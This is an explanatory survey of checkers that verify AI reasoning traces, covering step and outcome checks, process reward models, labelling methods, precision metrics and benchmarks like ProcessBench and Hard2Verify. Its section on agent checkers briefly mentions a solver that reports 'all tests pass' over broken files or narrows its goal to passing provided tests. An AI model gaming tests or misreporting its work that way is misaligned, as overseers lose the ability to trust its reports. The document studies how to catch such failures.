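# Verification of AI Reasoning Traces by Second-Stage Checkers

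## What is a second-stage checker, and what does it check?

A second-stage checker is a process that judges an AI system's work, either during the work or after it is finished. The system, called the *solver*, answers a question or carries out a task. The *checker* reads the solver's work and returns a verdict. Most checkers are language models themselves, but some are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. Much of the research literature calls them "verifiers". Checkers are useful because solvers write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a second checking mechanism as the dominant remedy for this problem. It lists trained step scorers, self-checking schemes, fact checkers that use tools, and formal proof assistants among the kinds that researchers proposed between 2023 and 2025.

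A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every next *token* (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. Training on large bodies of text sets those probabilities, and further training makes the output more useful, but no part of the procedure tests whether a sentence is true before writing it. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported that a fairly small model solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly.

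Those written steps are the core of a *reasoning trace*. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide step-by-step work into the query, the trace and the answer. For a system that uses tools, the trace also includes the documents it retrieved and its *tool calls*. A tool call is a structured request in the model's text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Software around the model runs the tool and inserts the result, and the model continues from there. The solver of Cobbe and colleagues had one such tool, a calculator that replaced the model's own guess with the correct result when the model wrote a sum in a special format. Current agents, models that choose one action after another to complete a task, search databases, run code and edit files in the same way. A trace is still text that a model produced, and it may not reflect the computation that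 led to the answer.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest arrangement, the checker receives a problem and a proposed solution and returns an estimated probability that the solution is correct. An *outcome check* judges only the final answer or delivered result, while a *step check* judges each intermediate step separately.

Checkers of agents need more input. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its checker the task, the record of tool calls and their results, the final answer, and the workspace the agent left behind, along with a snapshot of the workspace from before the run if one exists. The checker needs the workspace because a record can contain the sentence "all tests pass" even when the delivered files are broken. The system therefore separates evidence in the record from evidence obtained by inspecting the delivered files, and it does not pass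 a final outcome supported by the record alone.

Designers also deliberately withhold information from the checker. In *RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite and aerial images, the checker sees only the image and the evidence for the current observation, not the solver's earlier reasoning. *ReTAC* (2026), which answers spatial questions about videos, checks the solver's plan without access to the video, the reasoning or the candidate answer, in order to isolate faults in the plan. Sun and colleagues compile the list of acceptance requirements from the task and pre-task information alone. Otherwise a solver could narrow its goal to something like "the provided tests pass", and the checker might adopt that goal along with the solver's account of how well it did.

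Checkers vary as much in what they return. A single score is convenient for ranking, but it gives no reason and may barely distinguish one run from another. Sun and colleagues, who were arguing for a rival design, scored 180 recorded agent runs with an earlier scoring method, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. A verdict per step is more informative. The prompt in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives a model the problem and a list of claims from a solution attempt, instructs it to treat each claim as suspicious and try to falsify it, and requires exactly one label per claim, VALID or REFUTED. The checker therefore has no label for a claim it cannot settle either way.

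A written critique adds the reason for a verdict and often a remedy. For each step, the checker in *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) returns a label (valid, or one of several error types), a plain-language diagnosis and guidance for correction. A *generative checker* writes out its own reasoning before it reaches a verdict. A checker can also abstain. Sun and colleagues use five grades, from lowest to highest: "refuted", "unverified", "partial", "supported" and "verified". They never count a crash, a timeout or missing evidence in the solver's favour.

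### Soundness, evidence and tool use

A second-stage checker can check three separate things in a trace. *Soundness* means that each step follows from what comes before it, by correct arithmetic and valid logic. *Evidence support* means that the cited material, if true, guarantees the conclusion or makes it likely. *Tool use* covers whether the solver chose a suitable tool, gave it the right arguments, got a usable result and carried that result over correctly.

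An invented trace shows how they come apart. A user asks how much a region's electricity output changed in 2025, and the solver leaves this record:

1. Tool call: look up the region's electricity output for 2024 and 2025.
2. Tool result: 2024, 412 GWh; 2025, 448 GWh (eleven months).
3. Reasoning: the difference is 448 − 412 = 36 GWh.
4. Reasoning: 36/412 = 8.7%.
5. Answer: output rose 8.7% in 2025.

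The arithmetic is correct, and the tool use passes most checks: the call names the right region and years, it ran without error, and the solver copied both numbers correctly. But the evidence does not support the conclusion, because the solver compared eleven months of 2025 with twelve months of the earlier year. If the missing month matched the average of the other eleven, the 2025 total would be about 489 GWh, a rise of about 19%, but that month may differ. The tool result does support a rise of at least 8.7%, because a twelfth month cannot reduce the total.

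The solver could have made other kinds of error in the same example. If it had divided 36 by 448 and reported 8.0%, a soundness check would have caught the mistake without the source. If it had used full-year figures for the neighbouring region and calculated correctly, its answer would have been well supported but about the wrong place.

Lee and Hockenmaier draw a similar line between *validity*, which concerns the inference, and *groundedness*, which concerns agreement with the given information. Their example is the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. It is ungrounded if the source gives 1955, and invalid if earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, because those premises lead to 1955. Groundedness in this sense is a weaker requirement than evidence support. The figure of 448 GWh in the electricity trace is grounded, but the solver draws a faulty conclusion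 from it. A school mathematics problem usually contains every premise, so a checker mostly has to test soundness. When a solver looks things up, a step check has to cover both the logic and the grounding in the source, as *PRO-Step* (2026) argues for systems that answer from retrieved passages.

The boundary with tool use is less clear. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) applies four criteria to a tool result: whether it meets the step's objective, whether the arguments fit the user's intent, whether the call ran properly and returned the expected format, and whether it respected constraints such as access permissions. The result in the electricity trace meets the last three, but on a strict reading it fails the first, because the step needed a full year and got eleven months. It matters little which check compares "eleven months" with the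 claim about 2025, as long as one of them does.

### Where a check comes from and what it is for

A check can come from four sources. In a *self-check*, the model that produced the solution also checks it. A *cross-model check* uses another model. A *panel* combines the verdicts of several checkers by voting, weighting or discussion. For example, *TheoremForge* (2026) translates mathematical propositions into formal statements and puts each translation to a vote among a pool of seven models, excluding the model that wrote it. A *formal check* uses a program with fixed logical rules, such as the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step obeys those rules. Such programs are reliable, but only for the limited range of things they can check. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) contrasts them with model checkers, which can judge almost anything but are error-prone and hard to control.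 A formal tool also needs its input in a formal language, and if a model wrote the formal statement, the tool can certify the proof but not that the statement was the right one to prove.

Any of these can use information from outside the solver. A model checking itself may only reread its trace, but it may also run the test suite on its code, and the test results do not depend on the model's judgment. A member of a panel can open the cited document, and a formal tool can take its premises from a database. Any checker that fetched the December figure would settle the question in the electricity trace. Many facts about tool use can be checked without a model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a program that looks up in the record whether a call took place, the order of events and the value the system stored.

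The kind of outside information a checker uses probably matters more than the checker's identity. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the signals that can confirm a research claim, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below them, and a model's opinion in the lowest band. It cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

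The verdict then serves one of four purposes. A system can *select* a solution, usually by *best-of-N selection*, which samples N solutions and keeps the one the checker ranks highest. It can *revise* a solution. Kwon and colleagues, for example, send the diagnosis back to the solver, which rewrites the faulty step before going on, with at most three retries. It can *withhold* an answer the checker rejects. Developers can also *train* the solver on the verdicts by rewarding work the checker approves.

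### Acceptance rates, precision and checker gain

A plain accuracy figure for a checker can mislead. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a checker that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 95% of the time and is worthless. Two rates describe the checker better. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A user who sees only the accepted answers cares about a further quantity, the *precision of acceptance*, which is the share of accepted solutions that are in fact correct. With p for the solver's accuracy, t for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate,

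precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

*Checker gain* is the improvement over using the solver alone, calculated as precision minus p. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as "verifier gain". When a system repeatedly samples solutions until the checker accepts one, its improvement approaches this value, provided the solver has some chance of producing a correct solution.

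Suppose a solver produces 1,000 solutions, 600 correct and 400 wrong. A checker with a true acceptance rate of 90% accepts 540 of the correct ones. If its false acceptance rate is 30%, it also accepts 120 wrong ones, so precision is 540/660, or 81.8%, a gain of 21.8 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. A checker with the same true acceptance rate but a false acceptance rate of 80% is almost useless, because it accepts 320 wrong solutions, which lowers precision to 540/860, or 62.8%, and the gain to 2.8 points.

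Precision depends on the two acceptance rates only through their ratio, t/f. A severe checker that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones reaches the same 81.8% as the checker with rates of 90% and 30%, but it rejects 78% of all solutions and so needs many more attempts. The gain is zero when the rates are equal, and negative when wrong solutions pass more often than correct ones. Precision also depends heavily on the solver's own accuracy. With rates of 90% and 30%, a solver that is right 10% of the time ends up with a precision of 25%. That is a large gain of 15 points, but three in four accepted answers are still wrong.

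### How trained checkers began

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built a checker for GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems that they published with it. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a solver, labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the checker scored highest. OpenAI reported that a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a checker slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no checker. The labels had a known flaw, since a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

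*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervision of final answers with supervision of each step on the same problems. Human annotators looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right. The two approaches were nearly equal in final-answer accuracy, but models that learned directly from final-answer correctness had a faulty step in at least 12.4% of these solutions, against 3.8% for the best step-based method. Oddly, the predictions of checkers trained only on final-answer labels agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels, and training a solver against such a checker reduced the faulty-step rate to 5.5%. These percentages are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

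Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger base model, harder competition problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 labels on individual steps. This time step supervision also led to more correct final answers. Their *process reward model*, trained to score each step of a trace, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more than either a checker trained on outcomes or a majority vote among the solutions. The two checkers had learned from quite different training sets, which made the result harder to interpret. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which a large checker supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions, and step supervision again did better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the work as training a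 model by rewarding each correct step of reasoning, but in the paper the step labels trained the checker and the solver stayed fixed.

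## How does a checker judge a single reasoning step?

A checker needs a definition of a sound step, and definitions differ. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, Vacareanu, Pratik and colleagues (2024) asked a model three separate questions about each step: whether it is relevant to the problem, whether its arithmetic is right, and whether it contradicts an earlier step. In their examples, working out what Mr. Doe spent is irrelevant when the problem is about Mr. Benson, and giving Mr. Benson a $3 discount contradicts an earlier step that gave him $4. For arithmetic, the model only copies out the formulas, and a program computes both sides and compares them. The researchers added a fourth signal, *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigns the step's wording a low probability. Perplexity measures only plausibility, but it carried twice the weight of any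 other signal.

Some researchers use a weak form of validity, which requires only that a step not contradict earlier ones. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a stricter standard, entailment, under which the earlier steps must guarantee the new one. A step lacks *coherence* if it uses something the trace has not yet established, for example if it adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step produced the 42. *Utility* is how much the step contributes to reaching the correct answer.

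A plausible step can pass the weaker tests and still be invalid. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. The solution notes that the exponent is a huge positive integer, states that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and concludes that the answer is 1. The step is relevant, contradicts nothing before it and cites a true rule in familiar wording. But the rule applies when the exponent is zero, and here zero is the base, so the answer is 0.

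### Cutting a trace into steps

The simplest rule for dividing a trace into steps starts a new step at every new line, as Vacareanu and colleagues do. Other rules split at sentences or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a model's layout depends heavily on its training examples, so the same rule can produce a few long steps from one model and dozens of short ones from another. The checker gives one verdict per step, so if a long step contains three correct inferences and one wrong one, the verdict does not show which is wrong. A step like "now let us simplify" contains nothing to check.

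Some developers have a model choose where each step begins and ends. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method that sets these boundaries according to the model's confidence. Work with a regular structure is easier to divide. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, represents each step as an action, a list of objects and a list of parameters, and its checker can report which of these is wrong.

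### Labelling the steps

Developers need labeled steps to train a checker. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. Annotators could mark a step as positive, negative or neutral, and the neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps.

Human labels depend on the instructions annotators receive. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look for the first significant error, a step that is wrong or that the solver would have to revise to reach the correct solution. Steps before it count as correct and later ones as incorrect. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, a widely used test set of 3,400 solutions with expert labels, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM*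 attributes most of its checker's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference. Over three training checkpoints, the checker's flags before the reference step rose from 158 to 379, which is consistent with that explanation. But nobody has audited those early flags, and they could also be ordinary false alarms.

A model can label steps using written definitions. *VersaPRM* (2025) instructs its labelling model to call a step GOOD if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate to the steps before it and part of a reasonable approach. A true step that takes a long calculation to confirm counts as BAD, so the label measures ease of checking as well as truth. The reliability of such labels varies with what the model is asked to judge. In *PRO-Step*, human annotators agreed with 84% of a model's labels in a sample of 50 traces. A second audit compared the labels with those of a stronger model using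 kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labelling model had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information".

Sampled continuations avoid judging the step directly. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains, a model receives the problem and the first t steps of a solution and completes it N times. The step's value is the share of completions that reach the known correct answer:

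value of step t = (continuations from step t that end in the right answer) / N

If six of eight continuations from the end of step 3 reach the correct answer, but only one of eight from the end of step 4 does, the solution probably went wrong at step 4. This method needs an answer key but no annotators, though it takes a lot of computing. Running eight continuations from each step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. Binary search takes fewer. It tests the middle of a wrong solution, then searches the second half if continuations from there still succeed and the first half if they don't. It can find the first error among 16 steps in four tests, or 32 continuations, provided that continuations succeed before the error and fail after it.

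Developers then turn these shares into labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a threshold to a step's share relative to the previous step's share. If there is no previous step, or its share was zero, the current step's share must be at least 0.5. The researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the share itself as the training target, so the checker learns to score a step near 0.5 when half the continuations from it succeed.

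Another way to label a step is to have several models, or repeated runs of one model, judge it and use the majority verdict as the label.

### From labels to a score for the whole trace

The usual process reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. It reads the problem and the steps up to step t and returns a score r between 0 and 1. With y as the step's label, training adjusts the model to reduce

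loss = −y·log r − (1 − y)·log(1 − r)

For a correct step (y = 1), a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Zheng and colleagues also describe training on pairs of steps, where the model learns only to score the better step higher.

The meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the checker. A checker trained on human judgements of validity estimates the probability that the step is valid. A checker trained on continuations estimates the probability that the model completing the solution from that step will still reach the right answer. Researchers call both process reward models.

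Selecting or rejecting a trace requires one number for the whole of it. A system can take the minimum of the step scores, multiply them, or keep only the last. These rules can rank the same traces differently, as two invented four-step traces show:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
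| Trace B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Ranking by the minimum score puts B first because A has one doubtful step. Ranking by the product or by the final score puts A first. If A's final score were 0.72 instead of 0.90, ranking by the final score would put B first, but A would still have the higher product, 0.325 to 0.316.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is valid. If each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score is already based on the whole trace, and multiplying would count the same doubt several times. The minimum has no such interpretation, but it reflects how one bad step can ruin a proof.

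Multiplying step scores also penalises longer traces. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 give 0.61, even though every step of the longer trace is more certain. A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this effect. Vacareanu and colleagues chose it as a milder alternative to the minimum because they reasoned that one low score makes a trace suspect but does not prove it wrong. They used Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, as both solver and checker, and picked one of 40 solutions to each problem. On the GSM8K school problems, choosing by the combined step scores gave a correct solution 45.9% of the time, against 40.5% for perplexity alone and 29.2% for a random choice. Perplexity alone did better on three of their nine datasets.

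### Why continuation labels mislead

The share of successful continuations depends on the ability of the model that completes the solution as well as on the step. If a trace contains 7 × 8 = 54 and the model corrects the product to 56 in most continuations, most of them reach the right answer and the faulty step gets a high value. A continuation can also reach the right answer because a second mistake cancels the first.

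The opposite error is common on hard problems. Suppose the first step is correct, but the completing model can finish the problem only one time in ten. There is then a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight continuations will fail, making the correct step look like an error. More sampling helps only a little, because even with a thousand continuations, the share that succeed settles near 0.1, far below a threshold of 0.5. A stronger completing model would give the same step a different label.

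*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) measured how much noisy continuation labels harm a checker. The researchers started with 860,000 samples and kept the roughly 40% for which the continuation method and a model acting as judge placed the error at the same step. A checker trained on this smaller set was much better at finding errors in ProcessBench than one trained on continuation labels alone, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. However, the three checkers differed very little at picking the best of several solutions. This makes sense if continuation labels are a poor guide to where an error lies but a reasonable guide to whether a solution will end in the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) keeps the continuation method and tries to reduce the noise in its labels and the computation it needs.

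### Checkers that reason before they judge

To get a numerical score from a generative checker, developers often divide the probability it gives to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Writing out its reasoning first lets the checker redo a calculation or restate a rule before giving its verdict. Fan and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on ProcessBench with and without written reasoning, and its F1 score was 63.8 with reasoning and 47.5 without. ProcessBench requires a checker to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. F1 is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that flags every solution or none scores zero.

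Training a generative checker usually takes examples of good checking or labels for each step, and both are expensive. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a model's repeated checks to produce them instead. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a larger one checked every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the researchers randomly picked one written check that matched the majority at every step, and they trained a third model on the resulting examples, about 63,000 in all.

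The trained checker reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the training data came from single checks and 66.4 when the larger model was given the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the last result to anchoring, in which a checker that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. The lead over that method is only 1.1 points, but it is useful to do at least as well without an answer key. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The majority vote agreed with their labels on 89% of steps, and single checks agreed on 76%. If the mistakes in the 16 checks were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, so either the checks often fail on the same steps or some of the researchers' labels are wrong.

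The checker that scored 67.5 gave only a verdict on each step. A version also trained to write out its reasons scored 65.7, so writing out reasons does not always improve a checker.

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a model to check solutions without giving it step labels to learn from. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this last judgement is right and 0 otherwise. The model checks each solution several times, and training makes the text of the rewarded checks more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. If checking the steps carefully helps the model judge the solution correctly, training should favour careful checking.

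Their analysis shows when this can work. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y the true step labels, Z the written reasoning, and R the model's internal state before it starts to write. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e, the checker's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known. If the two outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the checker errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must add at least 0.43 bits about the step labels. The bound does not guarantee that the step labels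 the model writes after reasoning are accurate.

In mathematics, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 F1 on ProcessBench with only 3,200 labelled solutions, slightly below the 87.9 of OpenAI's older o1-mini. The gains were smaller for agents that use tools, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it omitted an action or gathered too little evidence, without taking any clearly invalid step, which makes the last term of the inequality large. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging outcomes, but its step labels got worse after an early peak. It had probably learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without finding the error.

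Long traces are also hard to check because a solver may try several approaches, abandon most of them and recalculate as it goes. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, first have a model condense the trace to the steps that contribute to the answer. Their checker then explains its judgement and gives the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. To reduce the number of expert labels needed, the current checker examines each condensed solution several times, and experts mainly label the solutions on which its judgements differ. The developers then retrain the checker and repeat the process, which produced more than 40,000 expert annotations. During reinforcement learning, the checker receives a reward of −1 if it is wrong about whether an error exists. Otherwise, its reward shrinks as the predicted position of the error gets further from the true one.

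On the developers' own test set, OPV scored 83.1, against 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model. This scoring counts any error report on a flawed solution as a success. When the checker had to name the exact step, the scores were 74.7 and 67.3. These are F1 scores that combine precision and recall on correct solutions, so they are not comparable with the ProcessBench figures above. The model from which OPV was built had already scored 75.5 for detecting errors and 71.1 for locating them, so by these measures training improved detection more than location. The method also relies on a faithful summary. If the condensing model drops or silently repairs a faulty step, the checker approves reasoning that the solver never produced.

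Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, check a solution in two directions. A forward check divides it into small claims and tests whether each follows from the one before, running Python code for calculations. A backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition of the problem. If a problem asks for the positive solution of x² − x − 12 = 0 and the solver reports both 4 and −3, the algebra may all be correct, but the backward check still fails the solution because −3 is not positive. To train one model to do both checks, the researchers generated examples with a language model and fine-tuned on 15,000 that reached the right verdict. They then applied reinforcement learning on 50,000 more samples, with the reward again based only on the verdict.

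The paper's main claim is that AgentV-RL's 4-billion-parameter checker beats a leading outcome checker by 25.2 percentage points. In that test, the checker chose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and picked a correct one 79.0% of the time. The best process reward model in the comparison reached 70.2%, and a model of the same size and family without the special training reached 72.4%, so the lead over the strongest alternatives was about 7 to 9 points. On GSM8K, the same process reward model beat AgentV-RL by 95.4% to 93.3%. Checking in both directions used an average of 8,349 tokens per check, against 2,560 for the base model, and took 2.7 times as long.

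### When a step rests on a wrong premise

After a wrong step, later steps may be correct inferences from a false premise. Take an invented problem in which a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens at €3 a box and sells every pen for €1. A solver works out the profit:

1. The shop has 12 × 8 = 86 pens.
2. The boxes cost 12 × 3 = €36.
3. The pens bring in 86 × 1 = €86.
4. The profit is 86 − 36 = €50.

Only the first step contains a mistake (12 × 8 is 96, and the profit is €60). Under the rule in *AutoPRM*, all four steps count as incorrect, even though step 2 does not depend on step 1. OPV would report step 1 and stop there. *BioPRM* allows several errors in one protocol but does not count a later step as wrong just because an earlier one was.

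*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) resolves this with a graph that links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A step with a mistake of its own is a *native error*. A step that follows correctly from its premises is an *accumulation error* if at least one of those premises is wrong. In the pen problem, step 1 is a native error, step 2 is correct, and steps 3 and 4 are accumulation errors. A solver correcting the work would have to redo steps 1, 3 and 4 but could keep step 2.

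A model builds the graph by reading the trace up to each step and listing that step's premises. Asking about every pair of steps separately took more calls and gave worse results, because the model tended to include indirect premises. The checker then examines each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only the listed premises. Finally, a program follows the links and marks every otherwise correct step that depends on a faulty one. A missing premise does more harm than an unnecessary one, since it can make a valid step impossible to verify. The larger models found about 90% or more of the premises.

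The graph helped most with accumulation errors. In GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers, GPT-4o identified 13% of these errors when it read the whole preceding trace and 45% when it worked from the premises it had listed. Its accuracy on native errors rose from 48% to 55%. The test used only 50 solutions with naturally occurring errors per dataset. Another model supplied the reference labels, although the researchers checked a sample and found few mistakes.

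Checkers that saw only the premises also rejected more correct steps. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on correct steps in the same wrong solutions fell from 97% to 89%. Missing premises explain little of this drop, because accuracy was only 90% when the researchers supplied the reference premises. With less context, the model seems to have become more likely to mark a step as wrong, whether or not it was.

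## How often do step checkers find the errors?

To test a step checker, researchers need solutions whose errors people have already found. They collect problems, have models solve them, split the solutions into steps and ask experts to mark the wrong steps. The checker then gets the same solutions without the marks. Its score depends on its skill, what the experts counted as an error, and the scoring formula.

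### Building and scoring a benchmark

The labels in *ProcessBench*, the source of several scores in the previous section, depend on expert judgement. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an examination. The annotators still hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Even among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest problem set, the first three experts agreed only 47.8% of the time. ProcessBench scores therefore exclude the cases that experts found hardest to settle, and probably overstate how well checkers find errors.

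Annotators mark only the first error because they can reasonably disagree about the steps after it, as in the pen problem above. Other benchmarks label every step and count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. The pen problem has three wrong steps under that rule.

Plain accuracy misleads for steps as it does for whole solutions, because most steps are usually right. Take an invented set of 100 steps, 90 right and 10 wrong, and three checkers:

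| Checker | Right steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Lenient | 89 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 91% | 33.3 |
| Careful | 81 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 88% | 78.8 |

The careful checker is the only one that finds most of the errors, and it has the lowest accuracy. *Balanced F1* corrects for this. With s for the share of right steps passed and c for the share of wrong steps caught,

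Balanced F1 = 2·s·c / (s + c)

The careful checker scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 1.6, or 0.788, usually written as 78.8. This is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which stays close to the lower one. The ordinary average would give the lenient checker 59. Tossing a coin for each step scores 50, but a checker can score lower and still be informative. For example, two of the lenient checker's three flags are right, compared with seven of the careful checker's 16.

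When the task is to identify the first error, as in ProcessBench, the formula applies to whole solutions. A flawed solution counts as caught only if the checker identifies the exact step where the first error occurs.

### ProcessBench and its easier measure

The solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, and the problems range from school arithmetic to olympiads. In 2024, trained step scorers mostly failed to generalise to the harder problems and did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to the school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set contained a step labelled as faulty.

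A year later, Wu and colleagues separated two measures on the same benchmark. On the easier one, the checker only has to notice that a solution contains an error. Most strong reasoning models scored above 90 on it, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 94.2. When it also had to name the exact step, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3 overall and 64.5 on the hardest problems. (These are again their own F1 scores, not Balanced F1.) Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the age of the solutions, which came from models that did not reason at length and made more elementary mistakes. The easier measure no longer separates good checkers from each other, though naming the step still does. Developers still use ProcessBench for new step scorers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), an older scorer trained on many step labels remained the best overall.

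### Hard2Verify

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the *Hard2Verify* test from problems that were difficult for the best models of the time. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step proofs without tools. More than three quarters of the samples are open-ended, so a checker cannot rely on having seen the final answer in training. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained.

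The project employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review, for a total of over 500 hours. Annotators marked 780 steps as wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps.

The researchers tested 29 checkers. Seven of them show the range:

| Checker | Right steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
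|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. On both benchmarks, the task was to name the first error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The drops have no single cause, because Hard2Verify had harder problems, stronger solvers, mostly proofs as answers and stricter grading. The 37.3 is also less precise than it appears, because the percentages published for the Qwen model fit a test on 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions rather than the full 200.

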